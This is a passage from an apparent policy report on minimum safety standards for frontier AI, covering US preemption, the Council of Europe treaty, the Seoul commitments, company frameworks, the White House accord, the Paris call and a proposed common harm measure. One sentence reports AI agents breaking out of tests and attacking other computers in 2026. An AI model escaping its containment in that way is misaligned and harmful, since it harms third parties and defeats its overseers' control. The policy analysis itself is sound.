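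Congress would also have to decide whether to compare whole laws or single provisions. If states could keep every provision stricter than its federal counterpart, developers would have to follow the strictest deadline from one state and the strictest audit rule from another, which is the patchwork that industry complains about. Comparing whole laws would be simpler, but a state could lose a good audit rule because its reporting deadline was too lenient.

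A default rule would settle whether a state law applies while its protectiveness is in dispute. If developers had to obey the law until a court found it less protective, a company would have to be sure enough of its case to sue. If the state first had to prove its law more protective, a company could delay the law by contesting it.

Butler prefers ordinary conflict preemption, which needs no such comparison. Under it, a state law gives way only if a company cannot obey both laws or if the state law obstructs the federal one. A developer can pay for two audits, so Illinois's audit requirement would probably survive. Schruers might reply that two auditors would then ask companies for much the same documents. Congress could reduce this duplication by letting one audit count for both governments if it covered everything either required.

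## International and voluntary minimums for frontier AI

State and federal laws cover only part of the problem, because a model trained in California can be sold in Norway the same day. Since 2024, governments and companies have produced four main joint texts on advanced AI: a Council of Europe treaty, a set of company commitments made in Seoul, a White House accord and a declaration in Paris. Only the treaty is meant to be legally binding, and it lets each government decide what to require of private companies.

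### The Council of Europe convention

The Council of Europe is a human rights organisation of 46 countries, separate from the EU. In May 2024 it adopted a framework convention on AI, human rights, democracy and the rule of law. Parties to the convention must ensure that people can find out when AI has affected their rights and can challenge the result, and that the risks of AI systems are assessed and reduced.

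Early drafts covered both public bodies and private companies. Eleven countries from outside the organisation also took part in the talks. According to press reports from early 2024, the United States, supported by Britain, Canada and Japan, pushed to limit the treaty to governments. The European Commission, which negotiated for the EU, resisted, and civil society groups protested.

The final text applies in full to public authorities and to companies acting on their behalf. For all other companies, each party must address the risks, but it can do so by either applying the treaty's obligations to them or taking "other appropriate measures", which need not be laws. The treaty also exempts national security activities and most research on unreleased systems. Private companies build nearly all frontier models, so each party largely sets its own minimum for frontier AI. The EU can cite its AI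 Act, while another party could cite voluntary pledges.

Parties may go further, because the convention preserves any wider protection that a party grants. The bargaining therefore did not limit what the stricter countries could do at home, but they lost the chance to bind the United States, where most of the leading developers are.

In practice, the treaty needed the United States, because without it the rules would reach few frontier developers. The Biden administration signed the convention the day it opened for signature, 5 September 2024. But the convention takes effect only after five signatories, including at least three Council of Europe members, have ratified it, and a year later none had. The American government has since turned against international rules on AI. In September 2026, President Trump told the UN General Assembly that the United States rejected any attempt to "construct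 a globalist scheme" to control the technology, as Karadeglija (2026) reported in *Canada joins calls for stronger oversight of AI*. The negotiators may have weakened the treaty to gain a member that will never join. Similarly, the low global tax rate did not keep the United States in the tax deal.

### The Seoul commitments

The companies' own commitments apply more directly to frontier models. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to assess their models for severe risks, set thresholds at which those risks become "intolerable", and not develop or deploy a model if they could not bring its risks below the thresholds. The Logic's *AI safety institutes form network* reported the pledge alongside an agreement among eleven governments to share research on AI systems. The companies included Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and one Chinese developer, Zhipu.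 Four more signed later, but DeepSeek, a Chinese developer that became famous the following winter, did not.

Each company would choose its own thresholds, so the pledge set a minimum procedure but no minimum level of safety. That probably explains why so many rivals could sign it. Nothing in the pledge stopped a company from being stricter.

The companies also promised to publish their safety frameworks by the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. Many did, though xAI produced only a draft in time and published its final version that August. In 2025, when twenty companies had signed, METR, a research group that tests AI models, found twelve published policies to compare. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) summarises METR's count. All twelve policies had some way of holding the company to account, and nine set capability thresholds and conditions for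 halting deployment. Only eight set conditions for halting development, although every signatory had promised not to develop a model whose risks it could not control.

Companies also disagreed with outsiders about what the pledge required. In August 2025, sixty British parliamentarians accused Google of breaking it by releasing its Gemini 2.5 Pro model before publishing details of the safety testing, according to TIME. Google replied that it was keeping its commitments, and no one was responsible for settling the dispute.

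The Paris summit did not strengthen the commitments. Olson's *Paris AI summit's pinky promises aren't enough to keep us safe* describes the closing statement as vaguer than what governments had agreed in Seoul, with more about economic opportunity than safety. About 60 of the more than 100 countries present signed. The United States refused, and its vice president, JD Vance, warned against "excessive regulation". Britain also refused, but because it thought the text offered too little practical clarity on global governance. Olson is a columnist arguing for stricter rules, but the refusals are a matter of record. Going by the reasons each government gave, the weak text cost the summit Britain's signature without persuading the more reluctant United States to sign.

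### When a rival is less careful

Several safety frameworks allow a company to relax its safeguards if a competitor lacks them. These provisions are the closest thing to a direct test of whether the least careful major developer sets the level of safety for the rest.

OpenAI's clause is the most detailed. Its Preparedness Framework of April 2025 lets OpenAI lower its own requirements if another developer releases a dangerous model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must judge that doing so does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, announce the change, and keep its safeguards "more protective than the other AI developer". Anterola and colleagues were still comparing this version with rivals' frameworks in July 2026.

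Anthropic used to have a similar clause. In version 2.2 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, from 2025, it wrote that if another company crossed a threshold without equivalent protection, "we might decide to lower the Required Safeguards", since Anthropic would be adding little to the danger. It would also have to acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to act. Version 3.0, from February 2026, went further and changed the main commitment. According to Semafor, Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development when it lacked adequate safeguards, and would no longer pause without a significant lead over its competitors. In a passage that Anterola and colleagues quote, Anthropic describes safety as "a collective action problem" and notes that the risk "depends on the actions of multiple AI developers, not just one".

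Google DeepMind's framework of September 2025 makes the same point, that its measures will protect society "only if all relevant organizations provide similar levels of protection". The previous version, from February 2025, also said that Google's adoption of the measures might depend on whether others adopted similar ones. Under Meta's 2025 framework, a model reached the most serious level only if it would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic scenario, so a model that matched what people could already get elsewhere would not qualify.

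The strength of the argument for such clauses depends on the hazard. If anyone can download a model that gives useful help with a biological weapon, a company that refuses the same help loses customers and prevents little harm, though a second model may add to the danger if it is easier to use or reaches more people. The argument hardly applies to loss of control, because each poorly controlled model adds its own chance of an accident. When a company's own agents break out of a test and attack someone else's computers, as happened several times in 2026, the victim suffers the same harm however well or badly rivals contain their agents.

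Suppose three developers' safeguards rate 9, 7 and 3 out of 10, an average of about 6.3. Under a clause like OpenAI's, the first two could at worst fall to just above the third, say to 4 each, which would lower the average to about 3.7. The least careful company would thus limit how far the others could fall. If a binding minimum first raised the third company to 5, the others could fall only to 6, for an average of about 5.7. If they judged 5 high enough to keep their own safeguards unchanged, the average would be 7. When companies have such clauses, a common minimum could therefore improve safety by more than its effect on the weakest company suggests.

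That is the worst case, since OpenAI's first condition could rule out a fall of that size. A company may also have a conditional clause without ever having used it. Anthropic's revision is stronger evidence, because a company known for caution weakened a published commitment and cited its competitors' behaviour as a reason. But it is only one case, and Anthropic might have made the change for commercial reasons even if its rivals had acted differently. The pledge it dropped was also among the strictest any developer had made, so dropping it did not bring Anthropic down to the level of the least careful developers.

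### The race to the top

Anthropic has long argued the opposite about competition, that a company publishing a demanding policy puts pressure on the others to match it. It calls this a race to the top. The dates are consistent with this. Anthropic published its policy in September 2023, OpenAI followed in December and Google DeepMind in May 2024, and every signatory of the Seoul commitments then agreed to publish one. Anterola and colleagues note that the EU's AI Act and California's SB 53 increasingly require such frameworks.

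In the autumn of 2023 the British government asked the leading companies to publish their safety policies before its AI summit. OpenAI and Google therefore had another reason to write one, and the order of publication doesn't prove that they were following Anthropic. But Anthropic's policy gave them a format to copy, and legislators could hardly have required companies to publish safety frameworks if nobody had known what one looked like. This fits Braithwaite and Drahos's view that new business practices usually spread before the law changes.

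The practice of having a framework spread, but strictness did not rise as steadily, since Anthropic loosened the policy that had started the trend. A law that requires a company to publish and follow its own framework does not prevent such loosening, because the company can write a weaker one. Banks weakened the Basel minimum in much the same way by using their own risk models.

### The White House accord

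On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Associated Press described it as an agreement to "self-police". The companies promised internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee to oversee safety. The accord has no legal force, though Trump called it morally binding.

Some of the signatories had asked for much more earlier that month. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had called for the industry to coordinate on slowing AI development, and Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI had said they agreed. Amodei also wanted the government to loosen antitrust law, which restricts agreements between competitors, so that companies could work together on safety. The accord's reported measures concern how each company governs itself, and none coordinates the pace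 of development across companies.

Trump had opposed regulation throughout the month, so the accord may be the most that his administration would accept. Aidan Gomez, the head of the Canadian developer Cohere, objected to Amodei's antitrust request on the grounds of capture. CityNews' *As the debate over AI’s safety rages on around the world* (2026) quotes him as saying that a few Silicon Valley companies should not be "setting the bar and trying to pull up the ladder behind them". Gomez has an interest too, since Cohere competes with those companies. But a standard that only the largest developers negotiate could easily suit them, and his objection would apply to this accord as well.

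Within two weeks, the White House and leading AI companies released a related document, the voluntary "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". Londono (2026), writing for the libertarian Cato Institute in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, sees it as a step towards a self-regulation standard. He calls it positive in many ways but thinks it leaves other questions about frontier AI unanswered.

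Companies may do more than either text requires. The auditor is potentially the most useful part of the accord, but under a voluntary accord an AI developer with a bad audit faces no penalty unless customers, insurers or governments choose to impose one, whereas the owner of an oil tanker that fails inspection loses its insurance. Meanwhile, opponents of binding rules, including the state laws the administration is fighting, can cite the accord as evidence that companies already police themselves.

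### What 21 governments asked for

A week before the White House accord, leaders and ministers of 21 countries, together with the European Commission, called for stricter measures, as Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*. They asked for mandatory testing of frontier models before release and for qualified outside experts to have enough access to judge the risks. They wanted governments to coordinate common standards and share reports of serious incidents. They also asked UN members to consider a new international body that could set standards, verify compliance and call states together when AI capabilities crossed agreed thresholds.

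Norway and Finland led the initiative, and Germany, Canada, Australia, Spain, the Netherlands and Singapore were among those that joined. The United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India had not signed when the statement came out. The statement was only a request, and Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) notes that it created no agency or testing regime and did not specify the thresholds.

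A strong text was presumably easier to agree on because the governments most likely to object were absent. That fits the advice of Downs, Rocke and Barsoom to start with a few committed states, but few frontier AI developers are based in those states. The states do have customers, though, and a country may be able to refuse a product that fails its safety tests, as the United States refused single-hull tankers. The September statement contained no threat to restrict sales, but if the EU and the other signatories made testing a condition of sale, developers might well test every model rather than lose those markets.

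### The Paris call

On 9 November 2026 President Macron brought governments and developers together, partly by video. According to the French presidency, this was the first time companies had joined such a call with commitments of their own. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) gives the official text, which the Dutch government also published as the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026). The declaration starts from the premise that frontier models "transcend national borders in their development, deployment and impact".

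News reports differ on who signed. Global News includes Japan, but the list from the Canadian prime minister's office, as relayed in Haber's *Yapay zeka risklerine karşı ortak adım* (2026), has only six countries (Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway). Japan's prime minister attended the meeting, which may explain the discrepancy. The same list has ten companies (Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral, OpenAI, Sakana AI and Synthesia) and four civil society groups.

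The commitments are more specific than those of the 2025 summit. ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas* (2026), which draws on the French presidency's account, lists the following:

- Developers will publish what they know about their models' capabilities, limitations and risks, and help qualified independent experts to evaluate them.
- They will have a way to shut a model down, and will strengthen their internal oversight.
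- Governments, developers and researchers will build a common framework for evaluating models, covering cyberattacks, nuclear, radiological, biological and chemical weapons, and loss of control.
- Signatories will publish the non-sensitive results in a standard format, in one public collection.
- Governments will clarify who is liable for large-scale harm and set up confidential channels for whistleblowers.

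Canada, Finland, the Netherlands and Norway signed both this text and the September statement. In September they asked for mandatory testing before release and a possible international body with powers of verification. In November they accepted a promise to help outside evaluators and an agreement to study a mechanism for cooperation. The November text, which the companies also signed, doesn't include the word "mandatory". The comparison isn't exact, because the first text made demands of others and the second records what its signatories will do themselves. No earlier draft of the Paris call is public, so outsiders can't tell whether the companies had a firmer version softened.

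Critics focused on enforcement. Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026) noted that the French announcement gave no timetable and no penalties. The French safety group CeSIA said the call lacked teeth (Stanciuc, *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*, 2026). Florian Martin-Bariteau, who directs a technology law centre at the University of Ottawa, told Global News that he had nothing against the content but that voluntary standards had not worked before. Laboratory evidence on non-binding minimums partly supports the critics. The planned public collection of results would make shortfalls easier to see, which could shame a company into improving or discourage the others.

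The missing signatories are a bigger problem than the wording. The US Treasury secretary had attended the meeting, but BetaKit reported that the American and Chinese governments, Google and Meta had not signed. Of the six companies in the White House accord, only Anthropic and OpenAI also signed in Paris. The accord carried no international commitments, while the Paris call asked companies to submit to a framework that foreign governments would help write. That difference may explain why the others didn't sign, but the companies gave no common reason, and the text is still open for signature.

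The call is not binding, so signatories may be as strict as they like or do nothing. Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, stressed that states could take different approaches to overseeing models. Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, wants to take up international standards when his country chairs the G20, the group of major economies, in 2027. Because the G20 includes both the United States and China, it is a better place to reach the missing parties, but agreeing on anything strict is harder there.

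### A convention at the United Nations

Others want a treaty open to every country. On 26 September Singapore's foreign minister, Vivian Balakrishnan, told the UN that governments should explore "the idea of a UN Framework Convention on AI Safeguards". His wording was more tentative than the headline of Garekar (2026), *Singapore proposes a UN framework convention on AI safety*. He thought it was too late to call for a halt because of the rivalry between the superpowers and the money at stake. He wanted rigorous testing before release, limits on what autonomous systems may do, and perhaps an institution to set technical standards, as the International Telecommunication Union does for telecommunications.

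A framework convention sets general principles first and leaves the hard limits to later agreements. This worked quickly for the ozone layer, where the parties could tighten the limits by majority vote. The UN climate convention of 1992 led to the Kyoto Protocol after five years and the Paris Agreement after 23. Its members have never agreed on a voting rule for most decisions, so they proceed by consensus. An AI convention that worked by consensus would give the United States, China and every other member a veto over each tightening of the standards. Governments might accept majority voting more readily on technical matters, such as which tests developers must run, than on whether a model may be released.

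Governments could also agree on a few prohibitions. The *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, launched at the UN in September 2025 with the support of more than 300 prominent figures and over 90 organisations, urges them to agree by the end of 2026 on lines that no AI developer may cross. None of the four texts sets such a line. Governments have less room to bargain down a prohibition than a numerical minimum, though they could still define the forbidden conduct so narrowly that it covers nothing any developer plans to do. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, has argued for a global floor, which would need a level that officials in different countries could measure in the same way.

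### A common measure of danger

Company frameworks do not yet provide a minimum standard. Anterola and colleagues compared the thresholds at which three leading developers promise extra protection, and the table shows their findings for cyberattacks.

| Company and version | Capability that triggers extra safeguards | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, February 2026 | No threshold | None |
| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | Enough help with high-impact attacks to add expected harm at severe scale | Harm caused |
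| OpenAI "High", April 2025 | Automating whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or automating the discovery and use of software flaws | What the model can do |
| OpenAI "Critical", April 2025 | Finding and exploiting unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or carrying out new kinds of attack from a general instruction | What the model can do |

Anthropic's earlier policy listed cyberattacks as a possible danger but put off setting a threshold, and the 2026 version dropped the category. Anthropic still tests for the capability, but its policy does not commit it to act on the result. Google's threshold and OpenAI's "High" describe roughly the same danger, but a model could reach OpenAI's first, because OpenAI's depends on the model's ability and Google's on the likely damage. No other company has an equivalent of OpenAI's "Critical" level. A company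 can therefore claim to meet the Seoul commitments as fully as its rivals while promising much less.

The paper proposes a common minimum with a shared way of measuring it, which would leave companies free to be stricter. For cyberattacks and biological weapons, the measure is the extra harm expected each year because the model exists. An analyst lists the main types of attack and, for each, multiplies the number of attempts by the chance of success and the average damage, once with the model and once without it. The analyst then adjusts the total difference for how the company releases the model.

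Suppose criminals attempt an attack 1,000 times a year and succeed 2 percent of the time, and each success causes $5 million of damage. The expected harm is $100 million a year. If a company offers a model through its own servers and criminals use it, they make 1,500 attempts and succeed 3 percent of the time. The expected harm rises to $225 million, so the model adds $125 million. Suppose the added harm would double to $250 million if the company published the model for anyone to download and modify, and fall to $25 million if it limited the model to vetted customers. Under a threshold of $200 million in added harm, the company could offer the model through its own servers but would need more safeguards before letting people download it. A threshold based only on computing power lacks this advantage because it treats all three kinds of release alike.

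The result is very sensitive to the estimates. If the success rate with the model were 4 percent instead of 3, the added harm would be $200 million, and the model would reach the threshold without any change in how the company released it. Such estimates are also rough. For global cybercrime, the paper starts from about $500 billion a year, with a range from $100 billion to $1 trillion, while losses reported to the FBI in 2024 came to $16.6 billion. Anterola and colleagues describe their other numbers as illustrative and want expert estimates and audited evidence to replace them. Until then, whoever chooses the estimates can largely determine the result, which is a strong reason not to leave the calculation to the developer.

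For biological weapons, they found too little evidence to support any figure. For AI that automates AI research, they drop the estimate of harm. Instead, they would measure the usual pace of AI progress and treat a model as over the threshold if it clearly sped up progress beyond that trend. They think this test covers the wording of all three companies. The test could detect an acceleration late, since it has to show up in the data first, and a gradual speed-up across the whole industry might be mistaken for the usual trend.

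Anterola and colleagues argue that a company with weaker or vaguer thresholds pressures the others to match it, though they do not document a case. Their remedy also has two stages. Outside experts could begin comparing companies on a common scale now, and the Paris signatories' planned framework is an obvious place to try it. Penalties would have to wait for an oversight body with the power to audit.
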